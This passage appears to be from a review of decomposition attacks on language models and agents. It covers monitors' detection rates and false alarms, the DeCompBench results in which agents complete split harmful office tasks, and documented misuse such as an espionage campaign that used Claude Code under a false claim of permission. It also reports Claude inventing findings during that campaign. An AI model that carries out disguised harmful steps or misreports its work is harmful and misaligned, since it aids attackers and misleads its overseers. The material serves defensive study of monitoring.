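The detector also raised many false alarms. In one test, a tenth of the prompts were harmful. When the single-prompt detector caught 90% of them, only 15.6% of its flags were right. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones but raise 577 flags in all. The other 487 would fall on harmless prompts, which gives a false-positive rate of 54%. (The paper has a column for the false-positive rate, but its values equal one minus the share of flags that are right, which is a different quantity.)

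Detection would probably be easier on ordinary traffic than these numbers suggest, because the harmless prompts also came from a set of questions close to dangerous subjects. A classifier could more easily separate harmful biology from recipes and holiday plans. But biologists and their students are the people most likely to ask similar questions for good reasons, and most of the false alarms would be about their questions.

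The labels also depend on where a prompt came from. The test could label two identical questions about cell membranes differently, marking one harmful because it came from splitting a BSD question. A grader that passed both would be following its policy correctly but would lose points. An AUC of 0.60 therefore reflects both the classifier's mistakes and pieces that contain nothing to detect.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious prompts

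A monitor with access to a user's history has more evidence to use. The simplest kind reads the last few dozen prompts together. It worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful. However, an attacker who also asks many harmless questions can push earlier pieces of the attack out of the set of prompts it reads.

Brown and colleagues therefore built a stateful monitor that chooses what to remember:

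1. The fine-tuned Llama-Guard gives each prompt a suspicion score.
2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, called the buffer, however old they are.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that the user is harmful, the provider refuses further requests.

The researchers tested this on simulated histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With the fine-tuned Llama-Guard as the final judge, AUC rose only from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse than the fine-tuned classifier at judging a single prompt but better at finding a pattern among 30. Judging users is also somewhat easier, because a harmful user may have sent several harmful prompts.

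The buffer still depends on judging prompts one at a time, because it keeps a prompt only if it looks more suspicious than most of the user's others. In the payroll case, the manager's two requests for totals look like ordinary budget queries. If she made hundreds of queries, the buffer could easily drop one of the two, and the judge couldn't subtract one total from the other.

Harmful prompts that are rare in a user's history are a particular problem. The researchers varied the proportion of harmful prompts from one in 10 to one in 4,000. When they set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct. This accuracy hardly changed as harmful prompts became rarer, which the researchers take as a sign that the buffer copes with noise.

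The steady figure may instead reflect the proportion of harmful users in the test more than the monitor's ability to find them. If these histories also had at most 400 prompts, then at a rate of one harmful prompt in 4,000, at least 90% of the supposedly harmful users would have sent no harmful prompt. The monitor could catch 90% of the supposedly harmful users only by also flagging nearly nine in ten innocent users.

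Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, also found that combining a user's sessions improves detection. They compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, some with attacks spread over separate sessions. A language model that judged each session alone detected 44.6% of the attacks, and one that read the user's 20 most suspicious messages detected 72.0%. Their own method detected 75.0%. It checks each session's outputs against an expert-written list of the components that various attacks require, and keeps a running inventory of those the user has obtained. If about half the scenarios were attacks, the last two detectors differed by only about five attacks, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions.

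The inventory may be harder to overload than the 20-message detector. When Isak and Dressman added 25 copies of one session's messages to attack histories, the detector's success rate fell from 59% to 43%, presumably because the copies displaced other evidence. The trend is irregular, since the rate had risen to 71% with 15 copies. The inventory ignores duplicates, and its rate fell less, from 73% to 66%. However, it can only recognise attacks whose components experts have listed in advance, and any per-user record starts empty when the attacker opens a new account.

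Brown and colleagues acknowledge the problem of multiple accounts. They argue that opening accounts takes time and money, that stricter identity or payment checks would increase both, and that switching between accounts may itself look unusual.

### Nine attackers and 10,000 innocent users

Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are attackers, and a monitor flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent users. Blocking every flagged account would stop nine attackers and shut out about 10,000 innocent people, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or one innocent user in 110,000.

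The buffer monitor probably falls far short of even the 1% rate. If the suspicion scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 that catches 90% of attackers will also flag about 40% of innocent users, or 400,000 people. A stricter cut-off that flags only 1% of innocent users would catch about 21% of attackers, or two of the ten.

A weak flag can still help a provider decide whom to examine more closely. A random user has a one in 100,000 chance of being an attacker, and a flag raises that chance about ninetyfold. If the provider ran a second check with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes, about eight attackers and 100 innocent users would remain, few enough for people to review. But the mistakes would often be related. If one monitor flags a virology student because of their questions, another monitor that reads the same history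 is likely to flag them too.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that groups similar requests from different users, without relying on accounts, and sends a group to a language model when enough suspicion builds up. Their traffic was simulated, and they counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%.

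When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the standard one. At that rate, in a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the new monitor would wrongly refuse something in about 400 of the harmless ones. False alarms would outnumber harmful conversations, even though harmful traffic was far more common than a provider would normally expect.

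### A baseline chosen to be low

As in the vulnerable-code experiment, the uplift depended heavily on which weak model the attacker had. Qwen2.5-7B scored near chance because the researchers had selected questions that it failed. They also tested stronger open models that they had not used to select questions, using six pieces per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attacker's open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
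|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

GPT-5 added 10 points to Qwen2.5-72B and nothing to Qwen3-235B. Either model alone scored higher than the 50.6% that Qwen2.5-7B reached with GPT-5's help. Llama-3.1-405B gained 37 points, but its low starting score came partly from its own refusals, which further training could remove. Brown and colleagues did not tune the attack for these models, so better pieces might have produced more uplift. Gemini 2.5 added 12 to 47 points, so even a strong open model could gain from some guarded models.

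Selecting hard questions is a reasonable way to test whether uplift is possible, but it does not show how common uplift is, because the final questions are the 1% of candidates most likely to reveal it. Uplift could be large on these questions even if it were small across all the candidates.

### Answers that models agreed on

The researchers treated an answer to a BSD question as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it, and no expert supplied the answers. The models' agreement would be strong evidence if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, if each model was right 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong answers, fewer than 1% of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

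Real models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a concern for BSD, whose answers come from agreement among strong models.

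The difficulty filter could make the problem worse. If only 1% of the agreed answers were wrong, and Claude refused those questions as often as the rest, about 12 of the 1,227 refused questions would have wrong answers. A weak model that answered all 12 correctly would be marked wrong on each, so the filter would tend to keep them. In the worst case, nearly a quarter of the final 50 questions would have wrong answers, and an attack would score a point on each of these by reproducing the strong models' shared mistake.

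The true number is probably lower, because weak models share some of the strong models' mistakes and the filter would remove the questions where they do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the filtering, gave the expected answer to as many as 88.7% of the questions when jailbroken. This suggests that most of the expected answers are correct, though Gemini may also share mistakes with the other strong models. Experts would have to check the 50 questions to be sure.

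### From questions to laboratory work

Brown and colleagues argue that their test would remain useful even if open models caught up with guarded ones, partly because a weak model can be a cheap, imperfect substitute for a novice. Two studies published in February 2026 tested real novices instead. The studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, but got very different results.

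In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices had not obtained all the help the models could give. An automated test of a model could therefore overestimate what a novice would achieve with it.

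Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that modelled part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Four of 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%). The trial found no significant benefit from access to the models (p = 0.759).

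The trial did not rule out uplift from models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

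Since both studies used mid-2025 models, the difference in results probably comes mostly from the difference in tasks. Novices in the laboratory had to choose materials and handle living cells, which multiple-choice questions don't test. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to perform a technique.

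Participants in the trial could ask for whatever they needed, so it did not test decomposition. Someone who had to get the same help in harmless-looking pieces would presumably have gained no more from those models than they did. Newer models and more experienced users might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also gave participants an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

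## Tool-using agents given one harmless step at a time

The novices in the laboratory trial had to carry out the models' advice by hand. An agent, a language model that works in a loop and can use tools such as a database or a file system, carries out the steps itself. A split task then ends in a changed database or a sent message, so the attacker has no answers to combine. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents on DeCompBench, a set of 253 harmful office tasks. Each agent received every task both whole and as a series of pieces.

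### Tasks as graphs

The agents worked in a simulated office that ran real software, including a code store, a database, a chat service and shared file storage. Kothamasu and colleagues listed 335 actions an agent could perform there, such as reading a table or posting a message, each neutral on its own. They wrote 101 attack plans by hand, in eight categories inspired by an earlier benchmark, *OpenAgentSafety*.

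Each plan is a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. An arrow means one step needs the result of another. To send birthday cards to a firm's staff, for example, an agent has to look up the birthdays, look up the addresses, merge the two lists and post the cards. The two lookups can happen in either order, but both must be done before the merge. A program filled in each step with a suitable action from the list, so one plan could produce several tasks that used different software. One language model rejected implausible combinations, and another, GPT-4o, wrote instructions that stated the goal without the steps.

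Each task should meet four criteria:

- The whole task is harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on each other, so no single action completes it.
- Each piece is benign in isolation, but completing all of them achieves the harmful goal.
- A weak agent without safety training cannot complete the whole task, so an attacker needs a stronger one.

GPT-4o also split the tasks. Given each harmful task and a description of the office, it wrote three to nine pieces per task, 1,522 in all. A grader that checked each GPT-4o response without error would have stopped the attack at this step, because the request stated the harmful goal. A real attacker could plan with an unrestricted model instead, but the experiment doesn't show how well a weak model would split the tasks.

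### Inspecting the office afterwards

The researchers sent the pieces one at a time and cleared the conversation after each, to imitate an attacker using several accounts. Files, database rows and messages stayed as the agent had left them until the next task began.

Each task has about four checkpoints, and an attack fully succeeds only if it meets all of them. Fixed rules decide 74.9% of the checkpoints, for instance by looking for a particular database row. For another 13.3%, a program extracts a document and GPT-4o judges its content. GPT-4o decides the remaining 11.8% from the log of the agent's actions. Most of these checks inspect what the agent changed, so they are better evidence than the judgments in Jones and colleagues' code experiment, where GPT-4 read programs without running them. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 150 model-judged checkpoints and agreed with GPT-4o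 on 91% of them.

A task counts as refused if the agent explicitly declines the whole task or any of its pieces. All figures are percentages of the 253 tasks.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
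| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

The first six agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks and completed 15.7% of them. Splitting the tasks doubled its success rate, but it still completed fewer split tasks than any other agent.

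GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more split tasks than the other agents, which suggests that stronger models recognise more of the pieces. Refusals explain only part of their lower success. Sol's completion rate on split tasks was 20 percentage points below GPT-5-mini's, and its extra refusals can account for at most 11 of those points. Opus 5's rate was 25 points below Haiku's, and refusals can account for at most 8. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to overthinking, but they base this on their impression from reading the logs. They also ran the larger models only once.

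### Fewer refusals and easier instructions

Refusals played a part in only 2.8% to 32.1% of the failed split tasks, depending on the agent. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to execution errors. Agents sent malformed commands, failed to find the right table, or misread a value that an earlier piece had produced. No single cause explained more than 30% of any agent's execution errors. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's 198 execution failures, the first error came in the last third of the sequence.

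The execution error category includes every failure without an explicit refusal, so it would also include cases where an agent quietly left out a step it distrusted. But if most of these failures are real errors, better agents will make fewer of them. If Sol and Opus 5 refused as often as they do now but had no other failures, they would complete 83% and 85% of the split tasks, respectively.

Splitting a task hides its purpose, but it also gives the agent a plan. Over three runs, GPT-5-mini attempted 89 whole tasks without refusing and completed none, but it completed 72% of the split tasks it did not refuse. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 21% of the whole tasks it did not refuse and 33% of the split ones. The comparison is rough because the whole tasks the models did not refuse may have been unusual, but part of the rise in success probably came from easier instructions. By contrast, Brown and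 colleagues found that splitting multiple-choice questions lowered the score of a model that would have answered them directly.

The weak unrestricted agent was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 2024 with its refusals removed. Given whole tasks, it refused none, completed none, and passed 5.9% of the checkpoints. The researchers did not test it on the split tasks, so its score cannot show how much uplift the guarded agents provided on them.

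The comparison also leaves out what a person could do without the agent. The attacker in DeCompBench already controls an agent with access to the office's files and database, and an employee with the same access could do many of the steps by hand. In real intrusions, getting that access is often a large part of the work.

### Three guard models and 1,522 pieces

Kothamasu and colleagues checked whether the pieces were benign on their own by giving them one at a time to three guard models that had not been used to write them. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the pieces benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%.

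A task has about six pieces, and an agent that loses one will often fail, so the guards could have stopped more than 3% of the tasks. Qwen3Guard, the strictest, flagged about 53 pieces. Blocking them would have disrupted at most 21% of the tasks, if each piece had belonged to a different task. For Llama Guard 4, the maximum is 16%.

The 97% figure also lacks a control, because Kothamasu and colleagues do not report how the guards labelled the whole tasks. Pramod and colleagues point out that guard models are often tied to their own lists of harms. A guard whose list did not cover tampering with office records might pass most of the whole tasks too, and its verdicts on the pieces would then be little evidence of the effect of splitting the tasks.

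A human annotator labelled 150 of the pieces and agreed with the guards on 94.7% to 98.7% of them. This is weaker support than it looks, because the annotator and a guard would have agreed about 94% of the time if each had flagged 3% of the pieces at random.

The guards judged the requests without access to the agent's replies, the commands it issued or the files it changed. The result therefore applies to input filters, and an output grader that also checked the agent's actions might have caught more.

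### Pieces whose harm is out of view

Suppose a payroll manager asks her agent for the total salary of nine people, and the agent supplies it. The request and the answer are both permitted, and nothing else about that step would change this judgment. On another day, she asks the agent to pin a file called "totals" to the staff noticeboard. That request also looks harmless, but anyone who opened the file would see that it lists everyone's salary and that the agent should not post it.

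Some steps in DeCompBench are ordinary office operations that cause harm only in combination. Others refer to a file, and a guard that reads the instruction without the file cannot tell what the agent is about to do. Both kinds can be labeled "benign", but the label means that the first kind is permitted and only that the second shows no visible violation.

The error-free grader correctly passes the nine-person total. Its verdict on the noticeboard request depends on what counts as the response. If the grader receives only the agent's closing message that the job is done, it passes a step that the policy forbids. If the response includes every command and its result, the salaries appear when the agent opens the file, and the grader can stop the agent before it posts them. If the agent posts the file without opening it, the deployer has to give the grader the contents.

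The agent may also have written the file itself in an earlier step. The grader could have stopped it then if the response included the text and the text by itself was forbidden. If the agent built the file from parts that were each permitted, it might not have broken the policy with any single output before the finished file.

Deployers can therefore deal with some apparently harmless pieces by giving the grader more of the current step, without keeping any history of the user. This would not help with pieces like the nine-person total.

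False records are harder to classify. Tampering with audit records and other evidence makes up 24.5% of the tasks. Minutes that say a meeting took place on Tuesday look normal even if it took place on Wednesday, so a grader that reads the whole file still needs another source, such as the calendar, to detect the error. Kothamasu and colleagues do not report how many pieces were harmless in themselves, so the 97% figure does not establish how many an error-free grader with access to the files would pass.

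### When the agent remembers every turn

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) helps test whether the low refusal rates on split tasks come from clearing the conversation, because its agents can read all the earlier turns. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, turns 365 harmful tasks, most of them from earlier benchmarks, into conversations of about three turns. Only 30% of the conversations split the task into parts. The others leave it intact but add a layer that obscures it.

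Refusals still fell for all six models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 43.6% of the tasks when it received them in one turn and 15.4% when they were spread over several. GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell from 66.3% to 50.4%. The other four models refused 7.1% to 34.0% of the single-turn tasks and 1.1% to 9.6% of the multi-turn versions. Forgetting cannot explain the drop, because the earlier requests were still in the conversation.

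When Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, the agents refused 7.4% to 24.4% of the multi-turn tasks, compared with 1.8% to 6.2% of the split tasks in DeCompBench. They suggest that DeCompBench's pieces are more benign because they designed its tasks to be split. That may be right, but the benchmarks also differ in their harmful goals and in how they divide or disguise those goals.

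A separate guard was much better than the agent at using the conversation to detect attacks. On 100 of the multi-turn tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88% with no defence. LlamaFirewall, a set of filters on prompts and actions, reduced this only to 85%. A guard that checked the whole record of requests and actions so far against a safety policy reduced it to 16%. The guard was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model could recognise many of the attacks when asked to look for them.

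Li and colleagues report no false-positive rate for that guard. Their own defence, ToolShield, has the agent first try its tools in a sandbox and write safety notes for later use. It reduced attack success to 15%, and in a separate test the agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks. With a sample that small, the true refusal rate could still be close to 2%.

### The office as a record

An attacker who splits a question combines the answers privately, where no monitor can read them. The agents in DeCompBench start each piece of a task with no memory of the earlier ones, so anything a later piece needs has to remain in the office environment. An attacker with six accounts would leave six separate histories with the model's provider, but the agents run from those accounts would all have changed the same files and database.

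*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that separate identities hide the combined history that stateful monitors need. A shared workplace can reconnect the requests. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) formally defines a similar case, in which an attack spreads fragments over several runs and the forbidden capability appears only once all the fragments are together in storage that lasts between runs.

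Fixed rules were enough to decide most of the checkpoints, so an inspector can find evidence in the office. But those rules came with the task, so they already specified which row or file to look for. A monitor would have to pick out the harmful change from a day's ordinary changes without knowing the goal.

The monitor would also need access to the office's records. These belong to the firm that runs the office, and the model's provider may receive only the parts that the agent reads or writes. An attacker who owns the computer the agent works on also controls the records. Even in an honest firm's office, an agent that can alter the logs can damage the evidence, and the audit-tampering tasks require it to do so. The monitor therefore needs a copy that the agent cannot change.

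Timing is a further problem. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the goal. An alarm after the window closes may help investigators but cannot recall data the agent has already sent. In their split tasks, the median window was 10 messages long. All their monitors were poor at raising the first alarm inside it, even those that were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

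In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a defence that checks each action before it happens. It uses fixed rules to establish whether the firm authorised the action and where the data in it came from. It keeps permissions and its record of events outside the conversation, so text in a document granting approval has no effect. In the payroll office, such a system could recognise Tom's salary if the agent copied it from the database to the noticeboard, even if the request to post it looked routine. It would probably miss the salary if the agent had calculated it from two totals, because the result would match neither total. Zhang and colleagues report a bypass in which rewritten data no longer matched its source.

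The system is meant to reach the same verdict on a harmful effect however an attacker divides the task, but the paper describes this as an unproven research objective. Matching data to its source also interferes with legitimate work, which often involves copying text between places. The system denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

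## Recorded misuse and how it was found

Kothamasu and colleagues ran their attacks in a simulated office. Evidence of split tasks outside the laboratory comes mainly from police and from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. These sources cover only cases that somebody noticed. They would miss an attacker whose requests all looked harmless and who drew no attention in any other way, so they cannot show how often split tasks succeed.

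### A false claim of permission

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

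The group's software used Claude to divide each operation into technical tasks and pass them to other copies of Claude, which looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and extracted data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

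Each task appeared legitimate when judged in isolation, according to Anthropic. This was partly because the operators lied to Claude, saying that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Companies do pay people to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Such tests involve much the same technical steps as a real attack, but the owner has given permission.

A locksmith has the same problem when a stranger asks for help getting into a flat. The work is identical whether or not the stranger lives there, so the locksmith can't find out by examining the lock more closely and has to ask for proof of address.

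Splitting the work kept each copy of Claude from learning what the whole operation was for, and the role-play gave it a false, innocent reason for the part it could see. Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so the campaign is weaker evidence that splitting works on its own.

An error-free per-response grader would have passed many of the steps if the written policy accepted a user's word about permission. Requiring proof would have stopped those steps, but it would also have blocked honest testers who had none. Some steps also fitted poorly with the claim to be testing a client's defences. For example, Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which a tester has little reason to request.

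Claude mostly supplied labour, and the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which it connected to Claude with its own software. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. These details all come from Anthropic, which did not publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let outsiders check them.

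### Résumés for invented people

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) describes more ordinary requests, made from accounts whose users were apparently applying for remote technology jobs under false identities. OpenAI could not determine where the users were, but their behaviour matched schemes that others have linked to North Korea.

OpenAI identified two likely groups, core operators and helpers. The core operators tried to automate writing résumés that matched invented people to real job descriptions, and drafted material to recruit helpers. The helpers used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write to the core operators about their pay. People using the accounts also used it for coding assignments and for questions from live interviews as they happened.

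A grader that reads a single résumé cannot detect that the applicant is made up. Ten résumés from one account, each with a different name and career, are more suspicious, although a careers adviser's account could have the same history.

Other requests were less innocent, such as how to make a company laptop appear to be in a different country and how to avoid its security software. A strict policy might forbid answering these even if the grader saw none of the other requests. OpenAI does not separate what the model supplied from what it refused, so the case does not show how much of the scheme a perfect grader would have allowed.

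The scheme also needed people in North America to run the laptops, and it used ordinary remote-access and video software. OpenAI says it cannot assess whether the applications succeeded.

Brown and colleagues use this scheme as a real example of decomposition, and argue that to stop it, the provider had to reason over many users' requests. The way the work was divided supports their argument, because a helper's account could contain a few job applications and nothing about the operation behind them.

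### Public information in Las Vegas

Brown and colleagues' other example is the explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it blew up. The explosion injured seven people.

Police later reviewed the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber's use of ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he had looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that he asked where to buy fireworks, how to buy a phone without identifying himself and how much explosive he would need. TechSpot reports that he asked his questions over about an hour in the days before the explosion.

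Brown and colleagues mention only the three subjects that Fortune lists, and contrast them with a direct request for instructions. Hunters and people planning a firework display might ask about the same things. The question about quantity is harder to treat as harmless, because its wording may have revealed that he was planning an explosion, though the police description is too vague to confirm this. If it did, an error-free grader could have blocked the answer under a policy of refusing users who state a harmful aim.

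OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. If so, Livelsberger could have found the same facts without ChatGPT, though it may have saved him some searching. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said this was the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

There is little evidence for TechSpot's stronger claim that ChatGPT was instrumental in making the explosion succeed. Livelsberger was an experienced soldier who had bought guns and poured racing fuel onto the vehicle, and officials had not yet established what set off the explosion. Nobody can say how much ChatGPT helped him without knowing what he would have done with a search engine instead.

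### Attackers who revealed their purpose

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two operations from 2026 that show how uneven the pieces of a real task can be. The report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

In the first case, an attacker in Iran used free accounts in 16 single-operator organisations to develop software for spying on people in the country. The attacker split projects into web-development requests that were each benign. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker spread the work over smaller, later sessions. DeCompBench found the same pattern, but the refusal rates can't be compared because Anthropic doesn't give one for the split requests.

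The finished work included fake login pages that passed on people's passwords and a program that recorded their keystrokes. An error-free grader that examined that code could have stopped at least some of it, so ordinary filter failures probably contributed, as well as splitting the task. Claude helped build and test the tools, but Anthropic says the attacker did not use it to run live operations.

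Other attackers have turned to smaller requests after a refusal. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, trying to develop malware. IT Brew (2025) reports that the models refused clearly malicious requests. The operators sought help with the code step by step after the models blocked direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

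In the second 2026 operation, a self-described purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for supplier searches, requests for price quotes and tender documents. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane on its own, which made the activity particularly hard to identify.

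However, the manager also had Claude write briefings to a director that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A grader could have recognised the purpose from one of those briefings.

People who run a long operation have to report on it to their superiors, and they may reveal what they are doing if they use a model to write those reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for routine jobs in an influence operation, such as extracting usernames and formatting data. The accounts also used it to edit work reports that revealed their security precautions. Automated attacks in experiments don't require reports to superiors, so they may leave fewer clues of this kind.

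### What raised the alarm

In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic began an investigation after its biological safety classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make a virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

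The table compares how the six operations came to light. "None reported" means only that the company has not described such an alarm.

| Operation | What exposed it | Alarm from a check on one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Sustained activity | None reported |
| Job applications | Not stated | None reported |
| Las Vegas explosion | Police review afterwards | None reported, though ChatGPT gave warnings |
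| Spying software in Iran | Not stated | None reported, though Claude refused most openly malicious requests |
| Purchasing in Moscow | Breaches of usage and regional rules | None reported |
| Virology platform | Blocked request | Yes |

In the espionage campaign, Claude received thousands of requests at peak times, several per second. A grader that reads only one exchange cannot detect this rate. Many businesses also send automated requests, so a high rate does not prove misuse, and Anthropic does not say exactly which signal triggered detection. The company later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, so it evidently thought better content checks would help too.

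The virology case shows that a per-response filter can be useful even if it catches only one piece of a larger operation. Blocking that piece stops only one answer, but the provider can then investigate the account that requested it. That investigation could expose the whole operation, even if the filter missed 19 of its 20 pieces.

No such alarm came in time in Las Vegas, where neither the FBI nor the local police knew of Livelsberger as a threat before the explosion. A monitor that reviewed his questions together might have flagged them as suspicious, but the provider would have had at most a few days to act and would have had to distinguish him from everyone else who asks about guns or fireworks.

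Outsiders also provide leads. Anthropic began investigating a pro-Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Most of the operation's content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so identifying the operation depended more on knowing the content's origin than on anything in a single text.

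### From suspicious requests to banned accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic investigate accounts as well as filter responses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. After detecting the espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

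In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This number shows that account-level enforcement happens regularly. Judging how well it works would also require knowing how many attackers Anthropic missed and how many innocent users it banned.

Investigators may have to sort through a lot of harmless activity, even when they search only institutions they already consider suspicious. In a smaller search, Anthropic examined 30 days of biology work linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

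Banning one account at a time is slow if an organisation controls thousands. Anthropic therefore looks for technical signs that accounts share, such as the same reseller network, and tries to trace the group to the organisation behind it. If it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who don't.

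Providers can also limit which models people may use for sensitive work. One researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of Anthropic's weaker Claude models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked high-risk biology. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

Anthropic now favours limiting access to the most capable biology models to vetted users, because technical requests in this field often do not show whether someone wants to develop a treatment or a weapon. In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's classifier allowed most of the work, as intended. It was designed to keep novices from making known weapons, so a more accurate version would also have allowed most of the work.

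Vetting can also fail because an honest applicant may not know what the work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The programme in effect split a harmful task among them, so anyone checking the identity of a single researcher would have found a real scientist with a sincere explanation.

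### New accounts and other models

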